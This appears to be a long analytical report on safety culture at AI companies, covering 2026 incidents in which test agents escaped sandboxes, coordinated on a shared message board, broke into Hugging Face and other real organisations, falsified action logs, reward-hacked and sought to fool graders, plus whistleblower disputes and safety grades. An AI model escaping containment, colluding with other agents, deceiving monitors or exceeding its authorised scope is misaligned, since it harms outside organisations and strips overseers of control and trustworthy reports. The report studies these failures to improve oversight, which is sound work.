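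Results about hate speech may not carry over to dangers such as chemical weapons. Whether a remark is hateful depends partly on how the people it targets understand it. Judging whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work takes expertise in chemistry, so a vote among laypeople would be worthless, however diverse they were. Demographic diversity among testers could still help to find flaws, for example if a model gives the recipe only in a language that few testers speak.

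Functional diversity may matter more than demographic diversity. In the earlier invented example of an agent that took an administrator's password from a log file, a security engineer might think of checking the logs for passwords, while someone who trains models might notice that the company rewards the agent for finishing jobs but not for admitting that it is stuck. Ten engineers from ten countries could easily miss the problem with the rewards. Ability may still matter more than variety for hard technical work, such as finding a way around a well-built sandbox.

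The evidence for functional diversity in AI red teams is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical professionals who helped test healthcare systems found serious clinical risks that technical teams had missed. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals and fact-checkers rate the conversations in their fields, but they compared insiders with outsiders only on hate speech and stereotypes, so their results don't show how much the professional knowledge added. In DICES, experts and ordinary raters disagreed in their judgments, but we can infer little from that about who would have found the problems.

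A developer could test whether teams drawn from several professions find more faults than teams drawn from one. It could train a model to have a dozen hidden faults, such as using passwords it comes across or leaving mistakes out of its reports, and randomly assign testers to the two kinds of team. All teams would have the same experience, time and briefing. Graders who didn't know which team had written a report would count the distinct faults in it. The developer would need dozens of teams, since one brilliant tester could determine the result if there were only two. It would also have to compare the results with flaws discovered after real releases, because planted faults may be easier to find than unintended ones.

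## The agent incidents of 2026 and what companies changed

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers learned that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Nobody had planted these faults, so they show better than an exercise could how companies find and handle real ones. The questions to ask, as after any accident, are whether anyone had written down the threat, which safeguards existed, who noticed, how quickly the company told others, and what it changed.

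### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability, and it relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet.

The sandboxes could all reach one internal service, which supplied software packages. The agents used it first to exchange messages and later to escape the sandboxes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, traces the trouble back to the spring.

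| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, an agent that could not finish its task tried to reach the internet and failed. Others began leaving notes for each other on the shared service. | No known response |
| 26 May | Some agents reached the internet. | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
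| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the shared service. | Staff investigated an alert and traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents made the service crash. | Staff discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing. |
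| 8–10 July | Agents got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and found leaked Hugging Face credentials. | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. | Staff investigated an alert, discovered the link to Hugging Face, stopped the tests and told the public. |

The agents ran code in 41 places in Hugging Face's live data service, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

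Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out who was responsible when its staff came across stolen Hugging Face credentials during their own investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it already had. OpenAI went public quickly after the alert of 19 July, within two days, but this was eight weeks after its staff first saw agents using the internet without permission.

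### Why nobody stopped the tests

OpenAI had anticipated part of the threat. It had designed its controls to prevent unauthorised internet connections and to show what each model did on the network. It does not seem to have planned for agents in separate sandboxes working together, or for agents getting out through a service inside the controls. Many agents also shared one set of credentials for that service, so when one agent found a weakness, the others could use it too.

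The people at OpenAI who saw the warning signs could not act on them. One team saw the message board in May and the on-call staff saw it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had an incident plan for AI safety, but it had not defined which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate or who may halt a test because of them. It started to do so only afterwards.

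The repair in early July was also too narrow. OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used, but agents found another less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The experimental model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when a message board and internet access were available, and blocking one route did not remove whatever the model had learned about looking for such routes.

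Training had rewarded this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received full credit, which made similar cheating more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way its trainers didn't intend. OpenAI later reviewed one of the experimental model's training runs and found that the model had probed forbidden parts of its environment more often as training went on.

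Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the gaps in monitoring and governance, whereas CyberScoop reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did. Both accounts are right, but the failures they describe need different fixes. Better training might produce fewer agents that try to escape, but only a better response would have stopped the ones already caught in June.

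### Where the independent investigation differs

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on the experimental model, which OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

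One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. When agents were running out of time, others persuaded them to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments that might help the group. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but still joined in. Participation was above 90% among agents already established on the board when the attack began.

The two accounts differ most clearly on motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate valid answers. But the agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Hiding the solutions better would remove much of the temptation if OpenAI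 is right, but if Wijk and colleagues are right, agents would still have a reason to attack the grading system, and developers would need a threat model for that too.

The two accounts also seem to conflict on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of an agent's actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may be describing different logs, and the falsified entries were small and obvious trials. Still, a company that relies on such logs to supervise its agents should settle the question. In both accounts, the agents were trying to deceive software rather than people.

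OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. Wijk and colleagues could not test this because their agreement with OpenAI did not let them examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. OpenAI chose which dates they examined and could redact any non-public information, although they say they disclosed every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

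The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to help read them, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. Their evidence on what the agents did is still strong because they could trace most messages to the agent that wrote them. Evidence on what OpenAI's staff did comes almost entirely from OpenAI. No outsider has published an assessment of why the on-call staff let the test continue in June.

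Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. This warning gave the agents a reason to hide that they were breaking the rule.

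### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done something similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, including six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a security-testing company, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

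The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of an invented one. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and the code ran on 15 real systems. The model had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation.
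- An experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic relied on a written instruction when it needed a tested barrier. It says that checking every connection before the tests, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so at least one had gone unnoticed for about three months.

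The review also missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, reports that it happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it while collecting transcripts for METR, and then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

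Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said it had seen no model pursue a goal of its own. In September it wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test that gives the model a badly configured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The July explanation was reasonable for a model that had been told everything around it was simulated, but it fitted Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model carried on after recognising a real company.

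### One supplier and several developers

Semafor reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also got into outside organisations' systems during tests run by Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the incidents its customers disclosed came from a single flawed scenario. Irregular had invented a company name for an exercise and checked that it was not in use, but missed a little-known website that used it. In a handful of runs, models from different developers attacked that website instead of the simulated company.

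This explanation covers the Opus 4.7 case but not all of Anthropic's incidents, which Anthropic says came from three different scenarios. The open internet connection was the more basic fault, because an unlucky name would have done no harm if the models had been properly cut off.

Using the same test supplier makes developers fail together, though not necessarily more often. Suppose each of four developers has a 5% chance of using a badly isolated test. If they build their tests separately, the chance that all four are affected is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. If they all use the same test, that chance rises to 5%. But the chance that at least one is affected falls from 18.5% to 5%, and the supplier can fix the problem for everyone at once.

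Relying on one supplier is more dangerous when each customer assumes that someone else has checked. That seems to have happened here, at least at Anthropic, where neither the company nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. Recruiting testers from more countries or professions would have revealed this only if one of them had tried to open a web page from inside the sandbox.

Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. That leaves little time to recheck an environment before each use. The harmful behaviour was also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

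Not every incident that summer involved Irregular or an open connection, and ComplexDiscovery warns against treating them as one repeated failure. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looked up test answers on websites that an overly broad list of permitted sites let it reach. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access. EDRM (2026) says the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real software maintainers, although the institute found no resulting harm. A better sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent misused internet access it had been given.

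### Pauses, transfers and new monitors

OpenAI stopped using and training the experimental model on 25 July. In August it said that it had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI then required its strictest security for any work involving Astra or hacking. Many jobs stayed paused until they could meet that standard, and safety research was the first to move to the new systems.

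The most useful change may be OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts. If the staff on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch similarly had to show that it was unsafe, and OpenAI has now reversed that burden of proof. Fortune (2026) reports that the pause is automatic if nobody resolves the alert in time, so the rule depends less on an engineer's willingness to interrupt an expensive experiment.

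Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests. It also halted its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks. According to OODA Loop, most of that training later resumed, but some exercises still had to wait for a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a person.

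Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. This took substantial resources away from product development, but Fortune dates the first transfers to April, three months before Anthropic found the incidents in July. The transfers therefore can't have begun as a response to that discovery, though they may show that the company was already worried about security.

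Irregular disabled the flawed scenario and, Semafor reports, has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. It is also setting up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. Cutting off the internet is safer but makes the tests less realistic, since real attackers use it. A model that looks harmless in a sealed test may be more capable online.

These measures did not prevent further problems. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused work on its most capable models for 11 days, as described earlier. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

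Containment failed again within a month of OpenAI's report on the first failure. But this time OpenAI reacted within days rather than weeks, and stopped far more than the affected run. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is also better evidence of change than a new monitoring tool, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over a test result, before any customer could be harmed.

### Weak safety culture, or one that learns?

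The argument that OpenAI had a weak safety culture rests mainly on what it did before the break-in. The nuclear panel of 1991 wanted staff to stop and think when something unforeseen happened. OpenAI's staff found agents communicating without permission and let the test continue. Eight days later they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and testing resumed within two days. This may have been the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described, but someone would have to interview the staff involved to establish that.

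The argument that AI companies have a culture of learning from incidents rests on what they did afterwards. OpenAI published a detailed account that included its own mistakes and let outsiders read the agents' unedited reasoning. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had accused it of, then searched again on a far larger scale. Both gave up some training time while competing with each other. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic also gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk staff in October.

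Disclosure is weaker evidence of a company's safety culture when the company has little choice. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and found traces of OpenAI's systems when it investigated, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence because the organisations it had reached didn't know they had been attacked, but Anthropic began looking only after a rival's incident became public.

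The two readings mostly apply to different months. Before July, at least at OpenAI, people lacked the first habit of a high-reliability organisation, which is treating small failures as warnings about the whole system. After July, both companies learned a good deal from a large failure that everyone could see. Learning from small failures is harder and matters more, because the first large failure of a more capable model may do irreversible damage. OpenAI's response in September is an encouraging sign that it can learn from small failures, though the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

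We now know that the June alert mattered, but hindsight makes the earlier decisions look worse than they were. The staff on duty saw that alert among others, during a test in which they had asked agents to hack. If 1,000 alerts look alike and only one comes before a disaster, stopping the test each time would mean 999 needless interruptions. The response to the 5 July alert is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI's staff had confirmed that agents controlled part of the company's own infrastructure. They could see that this was serious without knowing about Hugging Face.

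Hindsight also makes the fixes look better. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is useful to know, but OpenAI built the monitor after learning what these agents had done, and the claim doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms or whether it would catch a different kind of attack.

Uneven searching also distorts comparisons between companies. Anthropic's list of incidents grew from three to four because it kept searching, which made its record look worse. A developer that has never searched its transcripts for incidents can still report that it has found none.

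## Testimony from employees: can staff raise safety concerns?

Employees often know about a danger before anyone looks for it, but the people writing a threat model can include only what they are told. If an engineer notices that log files contain passwords and doesn't mention it, the company will plan its tests as if no agent could find a password there.

Suppose ten engineers notice the passwords, and each has a 20% chance of reporting them. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten have watched a colleague lose her job after raising a concern, and each one's chance of reporting falls to 2%, the chance of at least one report drops to about 18%. Even with twenty such engineers, it would be only about a third. Fear can therefore have much the same effect as a shared blind spot, because it silences many people for the same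 reason.

Most of the public evidence on whether staff at AI companies speak up comes from leaked emails, resignations, open letters and one disputed set of dismissals. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI.

### Complaints about OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the terms. That July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive.

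In June thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". According to The Verge, their main demands were that companies drop non-disparagement clauses, set up an anonymous way to report problems, let staff raise concerns in public, and not retaliate against those who do. The signers accepted that staff should try an anonymous process first if their company had a good one.

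Employees also complained that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who said the company "didn't cut corners" but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true, since a team can complete every planned test and still have no time to investigate an unexpected result. Five senators then asked OpenAI how it checked whether it was keeping its safety commitments, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

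Employee testimony can reveal safety lapses that outsiders would otherwise miss. In a 2024 letter to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan recalled that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before a safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this and acknowledged it only after a former OpenAI employee spoke up.

### Warnings in 2026

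The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (29 September) reports the most specific warning of 2026. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response.

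These messages are better evidence than most because reporters read them and the employees wrote them before the break-in, so hindsight can't have shaped them. The headline is slightly unfair, since executives did answer the warning, but they put the schedule first, much as Boisjoly's managers did before the Challenger launch. It is less clear whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have caught the agents' message board, or how many other warnings executives received that spring.

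An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for raising safety issues. But outside security researchers said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed employees' internal messages. The company seems to have had trouble acting on warnings from outsiders as well as from its own staff.

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned that autumn after more than three years there. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises the essay he then published in The Atlantic. He objected to "iterative deployment", in which a company releases models in stages and learns from what goes wrong, because he thought fixing problems only as they emerge effectively guarantees failures. He wanted AI companies to learn from experts in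 nuclear engineering and aviation, who build in backups so that one broken part or one mistake doesn't cause a disaster.

OpenAI's reply is to compare AI safety to road safety, which improved through seat belts and better roads while people kept driving. Altman and Pachocki made the comparison in an earlier post, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It works if early accidents are small enough to learn from, but Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control would not be. Careful staging of releases also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests.

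Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company moved too fast for that to be realistic. If someone whose job was safety transparency felt this way, a junior engineer probably has even less hope of changing a schedule. Still, this is one person's judgement of what he could have achieved.

Other employees have tried to influence the whole industry. In July, after the break-in, more than a thousand staff from leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Within days, Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing. The letter and the resignation probably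 helped persuade them, although by then they also had the incidents themselves to worry about.

By November some staff doubted that their companies could ever release their newest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies should keep such models in-house, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

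OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report doesn't name any of the employees or include a response from executives to the accusation about profits. The "more than two dozen" sources also include people outside the companies, so that figure is not a count of worried employees. The report suggests that staff at both companies can argue about these questions internally, but not that they can change the outcome.

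### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones.

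Some of the three had set their Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to delete automatically. Greenblatt had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

OpenAI says the dismissed employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. OpenAI also says that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

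The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and with posts of their own. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and each gives a different account of the reason:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
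- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before showing his proposal to Greenblatt, had permission to talk to him, and had discussed the work with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups.
- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had read an executive's email. She had once had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

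The two sides agree on the leak inquiry, the phones and the dismissals. They also agree that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Nobody has publicly established who gave The Information its story, whether any of the three shared secrets, or whether their safety work influenced the dismissals. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person even though the meetings were simultaneous. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since three people can break one policy in three ways, and a company that suspects a leak may meet them simultaneously so they can't warn each other. OpenAI's silence is harder to defend. Privacy might explain why it won't publish the details,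 but not why, according to the researchers, it never gave them a written explanation.

To show retaliation, someone would need to compare the firings with how OpenAI treats similar conduct by other staff. If a sales manager also used disappearing messages with an outside contact and kept his job, the researchers' case would be much stronger. A third possibility is that OpenAI simply handled the inquiry badly. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni said part of him hoped so, blaming "paranoia and lack of sleep after a rollercoaster summer".

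The dismissals may frighten other staff whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three dismissed researchers that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His evidence is second-hand and he has an obvious interest, but people who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably avoid some that are. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless document with three outside researchers. Staff who remember both cases may conclude that talking to outside experts is risky, even if OpenAI was right both times.

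OpenAI could reduce this fear with little effort by writing down what staff may tell outsiders. Anthropic has told employees they should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a research leader said in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including one to set out what staff may tell outsiders.

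On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply, and no court or regulator seems to have ruled on the dismissals.

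The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Wang also worries that employees will be too afraid to tell those assessors what is really going on.

### Reporting channels and whistleblower law

Internal channels help people who don't know whom to tell or who want to stay anonymous. In the 2025 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a route to the board if the report concerned that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to prevent people from raising safety concerns in public. In October 2024, OpenAI published its own policy on raising concerns. But the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives had no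 trouble reaching them, so a better channel might not have helped.

California's SB 53 and EU law both forbid companies from punishing people for making certain reports. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, trainees, former staff and job applicants |
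| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act, or reasonable suspicion of one |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem | The company or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances |
| What the company must provide | Large developers: an anonymous channel, monthly updates to the person who reported, and quarterly reports to directors | Firms with 50 or more workers: a channel, an acknowledgement within seven days, and feedback normally within three months |

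SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many of the people who might notice a danger. A payroll engineer who finds an agent reading salary files probably doesn't qualify. California's older whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting illegal conduct. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An employee who reports a few misused passwords might struggle to show that the misuse poses such a risk. It could be easier to argue that the company has broken its own published framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

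SB 53's list of people whom staff may tell does not include outside safety groups or journalists, so the law would not clearly have protected a warning to Greenblatt. Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive are closer to what the law covers, but a proposal for industry-wide rules may not count as a report of a specific danger. An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. In such a case, OpenAI would have to produce much more evidence than it has given in public.

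The EU directive covers more people and lets them go public if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is unclear how much it helps someone employed in San Francisco. Since November 2025, people have also been able to send anonymous reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act.

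Regulators need reports from employees because a company may tell them little. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. A court has not yet tested these allegations. An employee who knew about even a few such incidents could tell investigators which records to ask for.

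Employees can also talk to the outside assessors who now work inside OpenAI. But Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Staff can't object to plans they don't know about, however strong their legal protection. Wiblin accuses Anthropic of privately circulating a draft federal law that would have overridden much state regulation of AI, and of doing so in a way that made it hard for its employees to object. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better, but blamed poor communication.

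### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest are more worried than the average employee, or they would probably have stayed. Some make sacrifices to speak out, which makes their sincerity more believable. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested. But someone can be sincere and still wrong about how often a company ignores warnings, especially after losing an argument there. Newspapers also rarely report warnings that executives acted on.

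Anonymous sources can speak without risking their jobs, but readers can't check which events the sources saw firsthand. If twenty people on one team all heard about a frightening test from the same colleague, their accounts should count as one. The open letter has the advantage of hundreds of named signers, but signing it was fairly safe because many others signed too and it asked the whole industry to slow down rather than accusing their own employer of anything.

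Most employees of AI companies have said nothing in public, perhaps because they are satisfied or because they are afraid. An empty reporting channel could also mean either. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. OpenAI's staff may complain more because they have more to complain about, because they feel freer to speak, or because journalists pay them more attention. Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have given much less public testimony, but that is a poor reason to think they can speak up more easily.

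Companies could make employees' silence easier to interpret by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them left within a year. If those people left much more often than colleagues in similar jobs, other staff would have good reason to fear raising concerns.

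## Assessments by outsiders and attempts to measure safety culture

To find out whether an AI company's staff are satisfied or afraid, an outsider can read what the company publishes, ask it questions, or observe it from the inside. Observing from the inside gives the best view, but the company must agree to it and can attach conditions.

### Grades based mostly on public documents

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material, such as system cards and research papers, and a survey they sent to the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in each area and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of their assessments, on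 a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | Yes |
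| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− | No |

The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Part of the link comes from the grading method, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If every area and indicator counted equally, answering would add at most 4.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points. That could put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud, since only 0.01 points separate them, but it is too little to explain why Meta scored twice as high as xAI.

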